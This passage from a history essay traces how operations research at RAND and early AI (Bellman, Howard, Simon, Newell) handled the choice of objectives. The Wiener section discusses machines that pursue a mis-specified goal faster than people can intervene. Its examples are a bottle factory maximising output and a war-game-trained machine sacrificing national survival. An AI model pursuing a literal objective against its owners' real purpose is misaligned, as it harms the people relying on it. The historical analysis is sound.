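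*Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) applied similar reasoning to air defence. Analysts often compared weapons by dividing the cost of each by the number of enemy aircraft it destroyed. According to the article, this measure is acceptable in many situations where the weapons do not affect each other, but a mathematical model shows that it can mislead when they do.

Suppose, for example, that 100 bombers attack a city whose missiles destroy 80 per cent of the bombers that reach them. The city can add interceptors in front of the missiles or guns behind them, and either would destroy half the bombers it meets.

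| Addition | Cost | Bombers it destroys | Cost per kill | Bombers that reach the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20 |
| Interceptors | $60 million | 50 | $1.2 million | 10 |
| Guns | $30 million | 10 | $3 million | 10 |

The interceptors cost much less per kill than the guns, but the guns protect the city equally well for half the money, because the missiles would have destroyed 40 of the interceptors' 50 targets anyway.

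Now suppose the missiles run out after destroying 40 bombers. With interceptors, 10 bombers reach the city. With guns, 60 bombers get past the missiles, the guns destroy 30, and the other 30 reach the city. The guns now cost only $1 million per kill, so they look better on this measure even though they let through three times as many bombers. The city needs to compare whole defences by how many bombers get through and how much each defence costs.

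These warnings bear on Stuart Russell's view that fields such as OR and economics have little to say about identifying the purposes people really want. Hitch would have agreed in part, since he wrote in 1955 that eight years of work at RAND had produced "negative rules" about criteria to avoid, but few positive ones of general use. But he considered choosing the objective the central problem of OR, rather than a matter for others, and he thought the only way to a good theory was to begin with a bad one.

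### The case for money

Hitch argued that criteria had been easier to find in wartime because so much was already fixed. An analyst choosing a formation for bombers could minimise losses for a given amount of damage or maximise damage for given losses, and both led to the same formation. Planning the whole Air Force for 1956 to 1966 was harder because it involved things that, he wrote, often "just won't add". The analyst had to weigh a force suited to nuclear war against one suited to small wars, and the chance of deterring an attack against dollars and lives.

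Measuring in money could solve part of this problem. Koopman had blamed some of the most glaring fallacies on using money to measure effort, but Hitch guessed that analysts went wrong even more often by refusing to use it. Many scientists and engineers preferred tangible measures such as tons of steel or hours of labour, but a plan that saves steel may waste labour, and prices let an analyst compare the two. Hitch suspected that the American economy was more efficient than the American military partly because businesses could measure both effort and results in money.

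He did not want to use it everywhere, and he thought money costs were irrelevant to all the examples Koopman had mentioned. Prices can also mislead. McKean noted that what matters about an idle truck is what the company could now do with it, not what the company originally paid. *What Is the Best System?* added that the dollar cost of a bombing campaign leaves out the lives lost. Above all, money measures what a country spends on defence much better than what it gets. Watts reports that Hitch and McKean were still writing in 1960 that there was no generally accepted way to subtract dollars from targets destroyed.

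### McNamara's Pentagon

Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and made Hitch his comptroller. Alain Enthoven, also from RAND, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis, RAND's name for its broader studies. Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) had treated defence planning as a problem of using limited resources efficiently, and Enthoven had written its appendix on the mathematics of maximisation. Watts points out that this mathematics is useful only to someone who has already chosen a criterion.

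Hitch introduced *programme budgeting*, which groups spending by purpose instead of by military service. Nuclear missiles on Navy submarines, for example, belonged in the same programme as the Air Force's missiles and bombers, so that officials could compare them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963) reports that each service had to submit several alternative forces, with the number of aircraft and the cost for every year from 1961 to 1967. For nuclear forces, the services also had to estimate how many targets of each kind would be destroyed and the losses on each side.

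In 1953, McKean had foreseen a difficulty with such budgets. Someone has to decide which purposes to list, and that decision is the criterion problem again. The magazine's example was the aircraft carrier, which probably looked like a poor buy for nuclear war but a better one as a mobile base for small conflicts.

McNamara defined cost-effectiveness as "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay", the kind of ratio McKean had warned about. The figures McNamara requested were better than this definition because they included the total size and cost of each force. The measures for tactical aircraft were weaker because they counted means, such as tons of bombs delivered and sorties flown, rather than ends.

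Military critics objected to who was choosing as well as to the method. Admiral George Anderson, recently retired, complained in September 1963 that analysts now worked above the professional military instead of advising it. Enthoven replied to critics that some people fought for a weapon because it "symbolizes a way of life". Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that the Pentagon favoured missiles over bombers because it counted targets destroyed, although bombers could also search for targets whose location nobody knew.

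The magazine also claimed that the Navy's expensive Polaris missiles would not exist if cost-effectiveness were the only consideration, since their main advantage was that an enemy could hardly find the submarines. That is true if effectiveness is measured by warheads bought per dollar, but Wohlstetter's work implied counting the warheads that would survive a surprise attack. By that measure, being hard to find made Polaris more effective, and it may have been worth its price. McNamara did ask for estimates of how vulnerable each weapon was.

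Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) says that OR takes its objectives as given, and quotes Enthoven's view that systems analysis "analyzes alternative objectives and explores their implications". Enthoven's view fairly describes Wohlstetter's work, but Paxson, who also did systems analysis, fixed his objective before he calculated. Hitch saw no clear line between OR and systems analysis.

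A later critic at RAND doubted that better criteria would have been enough. Stockfisch (1976), in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, argued that analysis had become "a tool of advocacy". The services knew that the Pentagon would use their studies to divide the budget, so they had a reason to produce studies that favoured their own weapons. Few combat models had been tested against real events, and analysts could choose models and data to reach widely different conclusions that looked equally objective. The Defense Department spent $176 million on studies and analysis in fiscal year 1974.

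Stockfisch wanted to give each service a larger but fixed share of the money and more freedom in how to spend it. The services would then have less to gain from misleading the Pentagon. But they would also make more of their decisions by their own criteria, the danger Hitch and McKean had described in 1953.

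## 1953 to 1964: dynamic programming, control theory and reward over time

Edwin Paxson's bomber study for RAND assigned no value to aircraft that survived the first strike. A plan for several strikes would have to value them, because each strike determines what is left for the next. In the summer of 1949, Paxson suggested that Richard Bellman, a visiting mathematician from Stanford University, work on "multistage decision processes", in which each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. Bellman later gave up a tenured post to join RAND, where he wrote more than 300 documents, according to INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*.

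Bellman called his method *dynamic programming*, and "programming" again meant planning. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's recollection that he picked the name in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story cannot be quite right, because Bellman published a paper with "dynamic programming" in its title in 1952 and Wilson did not take office until January 1953.

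### One choice at a time

Finding the best plan by comparing every possible sequence of decisions soon becomes impractical. With 10 options at each of 20 stages, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that a planner can use a rule, called a *policy*, that gives the right decision for whatever state the system is in now, instead of a whole sequence chosen in advance.

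To find the best policy, Bellman used what he named the *principle of optimality*. Whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If the fastest route from Leeds to London goes through Nottingham, for example, its second part must be the fastest route from Nottingham to London. In today's notation, the principle gives the *Bellman equation*:

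*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*V*(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is a possible action, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the action's immediate reward. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. *V*(*s*′) is the value of state *s*′, the expected total reward from then on if every later decision is the best one. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and "max" means choosing the action that makes the bracket largest.

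If the plan has a last stage, a planner can work backwards from it. The values at the last stage are easy to find, and the planner can use them to calculate the values at each earlier stage in turn. With 1,000 states, 10 options and 20 stages, this takes 200,000 evaluations. The method becomes impractical if there are too many states. If each state is a combination of five quantities with 100 possible levels each, there are 10 billion states. Bellman called this difficulty the "curse of dimensionality".

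One of Bellman's examples concerns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single mining machine. Each turn, the owner sends the machine to one of the mines. It either digs out a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks down for good and produces nothing. Bellman recalled that the equation for this problem arose in "multi-strike analysis", so the machine presumably stood for bombers that might not return.

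Suppose Anaconda holds 100 kilograms and Bonanza 200, and the machine digs out half of what a mine holds. It survives a turn in Anaconda with probability 0.9 and a turn in Bonanza with probability 0.6. Bonanza offers more gold on the first turn, an average of 0.6 × 100 = 60 kilograms against 0.9 × 50 = 45. But if the owner plans one turn in each mine, starting with Anaconda yields

0.9 × (50 + 0.6 × 100) = 99

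kilograms on average, and starting with Bonanza yields

0.6 × (100 + 0.9 × 50) = 87

The safer mine should come first because a working machine can still dig in the other one. Bellman's general rule for this problem is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of average yield on the next turn to the chance of losing the machine there. Anaconda's ratio is 45 / 0.1 = 450 and Bonanza's is 60 / 0.4 = 150. After two successful turns in Anaconda, its ratio falls to 112.5 and the machine should move to Bonanza. Bellman warned that this rule fails in more complicated problems.

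Bellman defined the best policy as the one that is most advantageous by "some preassigned criterion", so his theory starts after the criterion has been chosen. Charles Hitch, also at RAND, had complained in print in 1953 that analysts made that choice carelessly. Bellman did acknowledge one part of the choice, writing that when outcomes depend on chance, "we must agree" to judge a policy by an average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had given a reason to average utilities, but an owner who would be ruined by an early breakdown has no such reason to average kilograms of gold.

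### Toys and catalogues

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts Bellman's kind of problem into a standard form. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2021) explains that the modeller has to specify when decisions occur, the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the rewards. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

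Ronald Howard, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the model to a wide audience with *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. His best-known example is a toymaker whose current toy is either a success or a failure. He can advertise a successful toy or pay for research after a failed one. Either choice costs him 2 units of profit now and improves his chances of having a successful toy in the next period. An MIT OpenCourseWare exercise (2015) uses the same figures for an unnamed manufacturer.

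| Current toy | Action | Expected profit this period | Chance of a success next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Do not advertise | 6 | 0.5 |
| Success | Advertise | 4 | 0.8 |
| Failure | No research | −3 | 0.4 |
| Failure | Research | −5 | 0.7 |

Howard's method, *policy iteration*, starts with any policy, works out what it is worth, improves it, and repeats. Suppose the toymaker begins by spending nothing in either state, which gives him the highest profit in the current period. Let *g* be his average profit per period in the long run, and let *v* be the total advantage of starting with a success instead of a failure. Then

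*g* + *v* = 6 + 0.5*v*

*g* = −3 + 0.4*v*

The first equation is for a success and the second for a failure. The solution is *v* = 10 and *g* = 1, so this policy earns 1 unit per period.

The improvement step scores each action using *v* = 10. With a successful toy, advertising scores 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, and not advertising scores 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. With a failure, research scores −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2, and no research scores −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1. In both cases, spending the money costs 2 units and raises the chance of a success by 0.3, which is worth 3 units, so he should spend it.

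Solving the equations again for the new policy gives *v* = 10 and *g* = 2. Since *v* has not changed, the next comparison selects the same actions and the method stops. The toymaker has doubled his average profit. Advertising without research would have earned 5/3 per period, and research without advertising 17/12. In a problem with a finite number of states and actions, the method always reaches a best policy, because each round either improves the policy or shows that no improvement is possible.

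The answer also depends on how much the toymaker cares about the future. If he discounts later profits with γ = 0.9, he should still advertise and do research. But if γ is below about 0.69, he should do neither, because the extra chance of a success comes too late to be worth 2 units now. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which develops Howard's results, the mathematician David Blackwell includes the discount factor among the things specified before the problem begins. He also found the case without discounting "substantially more difficult", which fits Barto's explanation that discounting keeps the mathematics simple.

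Howard's real problem, which was a commercial secret, concerned catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. He worked on it through the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, as he explains in an account first published in 1978 (Howard, 2002). The model had about 50 states, with transitions every season. The reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. Sears could estimate the transition probabilities only because it already kept customer records on a mechanical addressing system.

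The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It gave up some profit in the current season to earn more in later ones, as the toymaker did. The analysts predicted a gain of a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. They first tried the policy on a selected group of customers whose purchases the company monitored closely, and then on everyone. Howard reports that the results closely matched the predictions. Sears could thus check the model against events, as wartime analysts had done. The check tested the profit forecast but not the choice of profit as the objective, which a company had little reason to dispute.

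The Sears team had found its policy by *value iteration*, which starts with a guess at *V* and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. This was slow on a computer with vacuum tubes, and Howard spent about six months looking for a more direct method. Bellman had already described something similar to Howard's method in 1954, under the name "approximation in policy space". Howard said he had not known of it, but that his adviser, Dr Kimball, might have.

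This was George Kimball, who had written the textbook on wartime operations research with Philip Morse. MIT's record of Howard's thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), names Morse as the adviser. Either way, policy iteration came from a student of the people who had counted U-boat sightings. Reinforcement learning researchers later built on Howard's model, so this is unusually direct evidence of a line from wartime OR to AI. But Morse and Kimball had treated the choice of a measure as part of the analysis, whereas policy iteration takes the measure as an input, in the form of a table of rewards, and works equally well when the rewards are badly chosen.

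Howard's *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964) recommended an extended version of the model for maintenance, marketing, finance and inventory problems. But in 1978 he wrote that he knew of only one other significant application of MDPs, in metals futures. He thought that people with suitable problems did not know the models, and that people who knew the models seldom met practical problems. *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018) still found few uses of dynamic programming in real decisions, partly because real problems are fuzzy and hard to formulate.

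### A cost chosen for its solution

In the early 1950s Bellman and his colleagues at RAND also worked on control theory. They tried to find the best controls with the calculus of variations, an older branch of mathematics that finds best curves rather than best numbers. Each problem needed its own ingenious solution. "Change one small feature," Bellman recalled, "and the structure of the solution was strongly altered." He eventually realised that the answer he wanted was a policy, and that engineers already used policies, which they called feedback control.

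In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a general solution for control problems in which the system is linear and the cost function is quadratic. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance or a correction doubles its effect. A quadratic cost function adds up squared deviations from the target and squared amounts of control.

Suppose a ship is *x* metres to one side of its course, and each minute the helmsman can move it sideways by *u* metres, so that *x* becomes *x* + *u*. The designer charges *x*² + 2*u*² per minute, where the second term stands for fuel. Now guess that the total cost from the next minute on is some multiple *p* of the squared deviation. The helmsman should then minimise

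*x*² + 2*u*² + *p*(*x* + *u*)²

and the best correction is *u* = −*px*/(2 + *p*). Substituting this back gives a total of

(1 + 2*p*/(2 + *p*))*x*²

which is again a multiple of *x*². The guess is consistent if *p* = 1 + 2*p*/(2 + *p*), and the positive solution is *p* = 2. The best policy is therefore to correct half the deviation every minute. A ship that is 8 metres off course moves back 4 metres, then 2, then 1, and the total cost is 2 × 8² = 128.

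The quadratic cost was attractive because a single number, *p*, describes *V* completely. Under most other costs, *V* can have a different shape at every stage, and the designer may have to compute it state by state. With several variables, *p* becomes a table of numbers and its equation becomes a version of the *Riccati equation*. Bellman had also noticed the role of this equation, but he saved the topic for a doctoral student, who decided not to pursue it. Bellman recalled that others, including Kalman, published in the meantime.

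A formula that is easy to solve may still describe the purpose badly. Squaring the deviation gives 8 metres to port the same penalty as 8 metres to starboard, even if there are rocks on one side. The weight of 2 on the control term is also a judgement about how much fuel it is worth using to remove a metre of deviation. If the weight is 6, the ship should correct only a third of its deviation each minute.

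Engineers can't get such weights from a fuel bill, so they often adjust them until the system behaves as they want. This is closer to how Dantzig revised his diet problem than to carrying out a fixed instruction. In 1964 Kalman asked the reverse question of which cost functions would make a given control rule optimal.

### What counts as a reward

All these methods require someone to specify the reward or cost before the calculation starts. In the memoirs that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman observes that control theory tacitly presupposes "that we know both the objective and the duration" of the process, and that with the problems of society, people do not even know how to make their objectives reasonably precise. He published this in 1984, so it does not show that he was worried about it thirty years earlier. His address of September 1953, printed the following year, mentions research on learning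 processes, but the general problem he set out did not include an unknown reward.

The methods also add up rewards over time, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the school that buys bread from the baker will forgive one late delivery but cancel its order after a second. A penalty of 10 points for each late delivery is wrong, because the second matters far more than the first. The baker can fix the model by adding "already late once" to the state and penalizing only a cancellation.

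The same repair works for many rewards that depend on the past, but it multiplies the number of states. If she supplies 20 schools and has to remember which have already had a late delivery, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Modellers therefore have a practical reason to leave history out, even when the customers remember it.

In a basic MDP, the reward for a given state and action stays the same for as long as the process runs. A toymaker who expects to care less about profit as he gets older cannot express this in the table above. The MDP thus has all five parts of the fixed-objective assumption. Analysts who disliked a policy could start again with different rewards. But because a policy specifies an action for every state in the model, a machine could follow it for years without anyone reconsidering the purpose.

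### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that nobody could stop in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that people can always control a machine because they built it. He cited IBM's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. He argued that people might be able to understand such a machine, but only after it had finished its task.

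An off switch would not be enough to keep control, because people also need to know when to use it, and a machine may act faster than they can find out. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with a nerve disease who have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because they no longer feel the position of their limbs. This reasoning is behind the warning that Russell quotes, that people who cannot step in once a machine is running must make certain that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

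One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Suppose the factory can make 100,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each but can sell only 60,000, at 15 cents. If the reward is the number of bottles made, the best policy is to make 100,000 every day. After 180 days the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles and has lost $180,000. If the reward were profit, the same method would lead to a policy of making 60,000 a day, and the owner would earn $540,000 over the same period.

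Someone could check a warehouse within six months, so speed is not really the problem in this case. Wiener's second example fits his argument better. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

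Hitch had warned analysts about bad criteria seven years earlier, but Wiener does not mention operations research. He drew on stories in which magic grants wishes literally, such as *The Monkey's Paw*, where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. RAND's analysts handed their results to officers who could ignore them, and Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar, but Wiener was concerned with machines that act on their answers before anyone reviews them.

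Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

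This is a good answer to one part of Wiener's article, which compared machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, where the machine can ruin the owner just by doing what the owner specified, without any will of its own. Samuel's subsidiary intentions could even make matters worse, because a program that maximises bottles may also derive the goal of buying more glass.

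Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears "largely unjustified", since computers had done so much good. He objected to blaming computers for human failings, but he also quoted and endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the danger from machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". An owner who asks for bottles when he wants profit makes that kind of mistake, and the 1960 article was about how long he might take to notice it.

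## 1955 to 1970: how Simon and Newell took AI away from optimisation

Herbert Simon helped companies minimise costs before he helped found AI. He taught at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where the Air Force and then the Navy paid a team to study how firms should plan production. From late 1952 the Navy project concentrated on a paint factory owned by the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company. According to Klein, the factory regularly made about 1,500 items, and sales of most of them varied widely with the season. Each month a manager had to decide how much paint to make and how many people to employ. If output followed sales, the company would keep hiring people and laying them off, but if output stayed level, it would have to store paint for months.

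The team expressed a month's costs as a formula, which Gelders, in *A Tutorial on Production Models*, sets out term by term:

*C* = *c*₁*W* + *c*₂(*W* − *W*′)² + *c*₃(*P* − *c*₄*W*)² + *c*₅*P* − *c*₆*W* + *c*₇(*I* − *c*₈ − *c*₉*S*)²

Here *W* is the number of workers this month and *W*′ the number last month, *P* is output, *S* is sales, and *I* is the stock left at the end of the month minus any unfilled orders. The first term is the regular payroll and the second is the cost of hiring and layoffs. The next three cover overtime, and the last is the cost of holding too much or too little stock. The aim was to minimise the total over the months ahead.

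Someone had to estimate the nine constants. A company's accounts show its payroll but not what it costs to keep a customer waiting, so the second figure depends partly on judgement. In 1954 Simon and Charles Holt, who led the project, expected their estimates to be "at best, extremely rough". They wanted a rule that would still work reasonably well if the constants were wrong.

The team chose squares because they made the problem easy to solve. The derivative of a square is linear, so minimising the formula leads to linear equations, and the best output is a weighted sum of forecast sales, current stock and current workforce. Carnegie still had no working electronic computer in 1955, but the team reported that working out the weights took three hours with a desk calculator, and applying them took five minutes a month.

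Squares also simplified forecasting. Suppose demand for one paint is equally likely to be 100 or 300 gallons, and the cost is the square of the gap between output *x* and demand *D*. The expected cost is

E[(*x* − *D*)²] = (*x* − E[*D*])² + Var(*D*)

The manager cannot change the variance of demand, so the best output is the average, 200 gallons. Simon proved a general version of this result, which lets a planner treat an average forecast as certain, but only if the costs are quadratic. If each unsold gallon costs $1 and each missing gallon costs $5, making 200 gallons costs $300 on average and making 300 costs $100. Simon later conceded that a quadratic function could not represent such lopsided costs, but considered it good enough for production planning in the 1950s.

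Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, claimed that their rule gave the best possible decisions, "the meaning of 'best' being clearly specified". They compared it with six years of a factory's records and calculated that it would have reduced costs by 8.5 per cent if the managers had used it. They also found that estimating costs at double or half their true level would raise the resulting costs by only 11 per cent. But if both percentages refer to the same costs, an error of that size would have more than cancelled the saving.

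Later reviewers were less impressed. Gelders wrote in 1974 that industry had not widely adopted the rule, and the first reason he gave was the difficulty of estimating the costs. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* (1978) found no reports of any company using it. It also recalculated the paint factory's figures and concluded that the managers could have made nearly all the saving by adjusting their reserve stock once.

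### Stopping at good enough

Klein argues that this struggle with scarce data and slow calculation led Simon to a new theory of how people decide. But the factory cannot have been his only inspiration, because *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) traces the ideas to discussions in the summer of 1952, before the Navy project began, and cites Simon's 1947 book on administration.

Economists assumed that people know their options, have complete and stable preferences, and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that people instead set an *aspiration level*, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. By 1957 he was calling this *satisficing*.

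One of his examples is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If the offers on successive days would be $13,000, $14,500, $16,000 and $25,000, he sells on the third day for $16,000 and never receives the $25,000 offer.

This may look careless, but it can be close to the best policy. Suppose he must sell within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. A seller who wants the highest average price can work backwards, as in Bellman's method. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, and his prospects that morning are worth

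(18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3 = $16,000

On the first day he should refuse anything below $16,000, so he can expect

(18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) / 3 = $16,667

The satisficer accepts $15,000 or more on the first two days and averages $16,333. He loses about 2 per cent, but he does not need to know the odds. Simon pointed out that a seller would need almost complete information about the chances of every future offer to calculate the best prices.

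The result depends on a sensible aspiration level. A seller who would accept $12,000 on the first day averages only $15,000. Simon thought that aspirations adjust with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are not. A seller who holds out for $20,000 and gets no offer close to that will eventually ask for less. The standard changes during the search, which the fixed-objective assumption rules out. Simon also noted that people may learn what they want only by trying it. For example, they do not know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some.

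Satisficing also offered a way to handle several aims at once. A person choosing a job may care about salary, climate and prestige, which have no common unit. Simon proposed setting an aspiration level for each, so that a job is satisfactory if it meets them all. Someone might look for a job that pays at least $6,000 and is within half an hour of home, without deciding how many dollars a minute of travel is worth. But these standards cannot rank two jobs that both meet them, and perhaps no job will meet them all.

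Simon applied the idea to linear programming as well. A planner can replace the objective function with one more constraint and accept any plan that satisfies all the constraints. In the earlier example of beans and milk, the cheapest adequate diet cost 120 cents. A planner who accepts anything up to 150 cents could also choose four portions of beans and two of milk, for 140 cents, if people prefer it. But a planner who sets a target can still forget something that matters. For example, Dantzig's gallons of vinegar would have passed any test that only required a certain weight of "solid" food.

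Simon gave satisfactory outcomes a value of 1 and all others 0, so a successful satisficer has also reached a maximum. Satisficing can take less work than other kinds of maximising because the search can end at the first satisfactory outcome. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight for each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ sequences, but by looking only for clearly good positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case.

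Simon's colleague John Muth, who had also worked on the paint factory, took the opposite view, arguing in 1961 that economic models "do not assume enough rationality". His theory of rational expectations later became central to macroeconomics. Simon complained in his 1978 Nobel lecture that leading economists had treated research like his as outside economics.

### Searching for a proof

In late 1955 Simon and Allen Newell, a researcher at RAND, designed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They developed it with the programmer J. C. Shaw. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, explains that the program treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of possible operations. The tree was too big to search completely, so the program used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising branches.

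One theorem of the kind it proved states that if a statement implies its own denial, the statement is false:

(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The proof starts from an axiom, (*a* ∨ *a*) → *a*, where ∨ means "or". Substituting ¬*p* for *a* gives

(¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*

In this system "*x* → *y*" is shorthand for "¬*x* ∨ *y*", so one can rewrite ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* as *p* → ¬*p*, which matches the theorem and ends the search. When no axiom led directly to a theorem, the program could work backwards by looking for a known result of the form "*q* implies the theorem" and then trying to prove *q*.

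This process checks whether an expression matches the theorem and does not maximise any quantity, so a clumsy proof counts as much as an elegant one. In their Turing Award lecture two decades later, Newell and Simon (1976) still described problem solving as generating possible solutions until one passes the test that defines the problem.

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the three men's next program, the General Problem Solver, or GPS. GPS compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce that difference. If the operation was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal.

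Suppose a baker's flour is at the mill and she wants it in the bakery. The difference is the flour's location, which she can change by driving a van. The van has no fuel, so her next goal is to fill the tank, which she can do with a can of fuel from the shed. She can then fetch the flour. Once it is in the bakery, no difference remains and the search stops.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) resembled the error-reducing mechanisms that Wiener and his colleagues described in 1943. But GPS worked with several kinds of difference, such as a lack of fuel and a wrong location, and did not need to add them into a single error. The programmer specified which operations affected which differences. According to Communications of the ACM, these methods worked startlingly well on textbook theorems but disappointed elsewhere.

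Newell and Simon had therefore dropped the number but kept the other four parts of the fixed-objective assumption. The goal still came from outside the program and stayed the same throughout the search, unlike the changing aspirations of Simon's house seller. The Logic Theorist, for example, could not replace the theorem it was given with a slightly weaker one.

Setting a fixed target instead of asking for the maximum can limit some kinds of harm. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had asked for 60,000 bottles a day, the machine would not have filled the warehouse with bottles he could not sell. But the man in *The Monkey's Paw* asked for exactly £200 and still lost his son. An incomplete goal like his can be harmful whether or not anyone maximises it.

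Some AI researchers still used numbers. Samuel's checkers program gave each position a score. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method they had developed for a robot called Shakey. It looks for the path with the lowest total cost. According to Communications of the ACM, A* was closely related to an earlier method by Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with AI, and much AI work on search was mathematically similar to optimisation.

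### An invitation to operations researchers

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research*. They called a problem *well structured* if it can be described in numbers, its goal can be written as an objective function, and a known procedure can compute the answer. Operations researchers had become good at such problems, but many decisions that senior managers face fail one or more of these conditions. Simon and Newell called these problems *ill structured* and proposed to tackle them with heuristic programs.

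Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Richard Bellman wrote to the journal to object. In their reply, Simon and Newell summarised his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman was right about the chess date, because no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

Their definition combined two difficulties. A problem may be ill structured because nobody has a method for solving it, or because nobody can say exactly what would count as a solution. The Logic Theorist dealt with the first difficulty. Finding a proof is hard, but a logician can check one line by line, so the goal is clearer than almost any goal in business. A manager who cannot decide between profit this year and growth over the next ten has the second difficulty, which a better search method will not resolve.

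In *Reflections on the Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, Fox separates these meanings. One is that nobody can completely define the problem, including its objective function. Another is that only weak general methods exist for solving it. Fox, who worked on AI for factory scheduling, thought the second was the important one. Simon (1973) argued that no real boundary separated well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that AI systems could handle ill-structured ones without new kinds of problem-solving process. Neither position answers Hitch's question of how to choose the criterion.

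For a few years, people applied OR and AI tools side by side to management problems. Simon (1987), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, recalled that the fields separated after about 1960, and that later generations in each knew little of the other's techniques. He urged operations researchers to adopt AI methods for the "ill-structured, knowledge-rich, nonquantitative" decisions of top managers. Fox described OR's methods as focused on optimisation and AI's on satisficing, although AI researchers were by then beginning to return to maximising.

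The separation may help explain why AI researchers were not taught Hitch's warnings about criteria. His articles were in the OR literature, and a student proving theorems by computer had no practical reason to read about convoy screens or the cost of bombers.

### How much of AI came from operations research?

Histories of AI long said little about this connection. The historian Philip Mirowski argued in 2003 that the standard popular account, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), had left OR out almost entirely, although McCorduck's interviews contained evidence of the connection. Shaw had told her in 1975 that he saw AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research". Mirowski also cited Simon's recollections, the concentration of early AI work at RAND, and the military officials who paid for AI as a contribution to command and logistics. In his view, Newell and Simon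 wanted to move beyond OR's specialised services and address the decisions that generals and chief executives make.

Mamo (2011) supports part of this account in *Post-Industrial Engineering*. He traces AI to attempts to automate decisions in large organisations but describes these decisions as routine, whereas Mirowski emphasises the unusual ones that reach the top of an organisation.

The case for OR's influence is strong for Simon and his collaborators, but much weaker for AI as a whole. Penn's doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, compares the early careers of four founders and finds that only Simon drew mainly on management science and OR. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, drew on statistics and the economics of Friedrich Hayek. John McCarthy drew on automatic coding and teaching methods, and Marvin Minsky on cybernetics. Even Newell had another source for his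 interest in heuristics. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, report that as a physics student Newell took every course taught by George Polya, a mathematician who wrote a famous book on problem solving.

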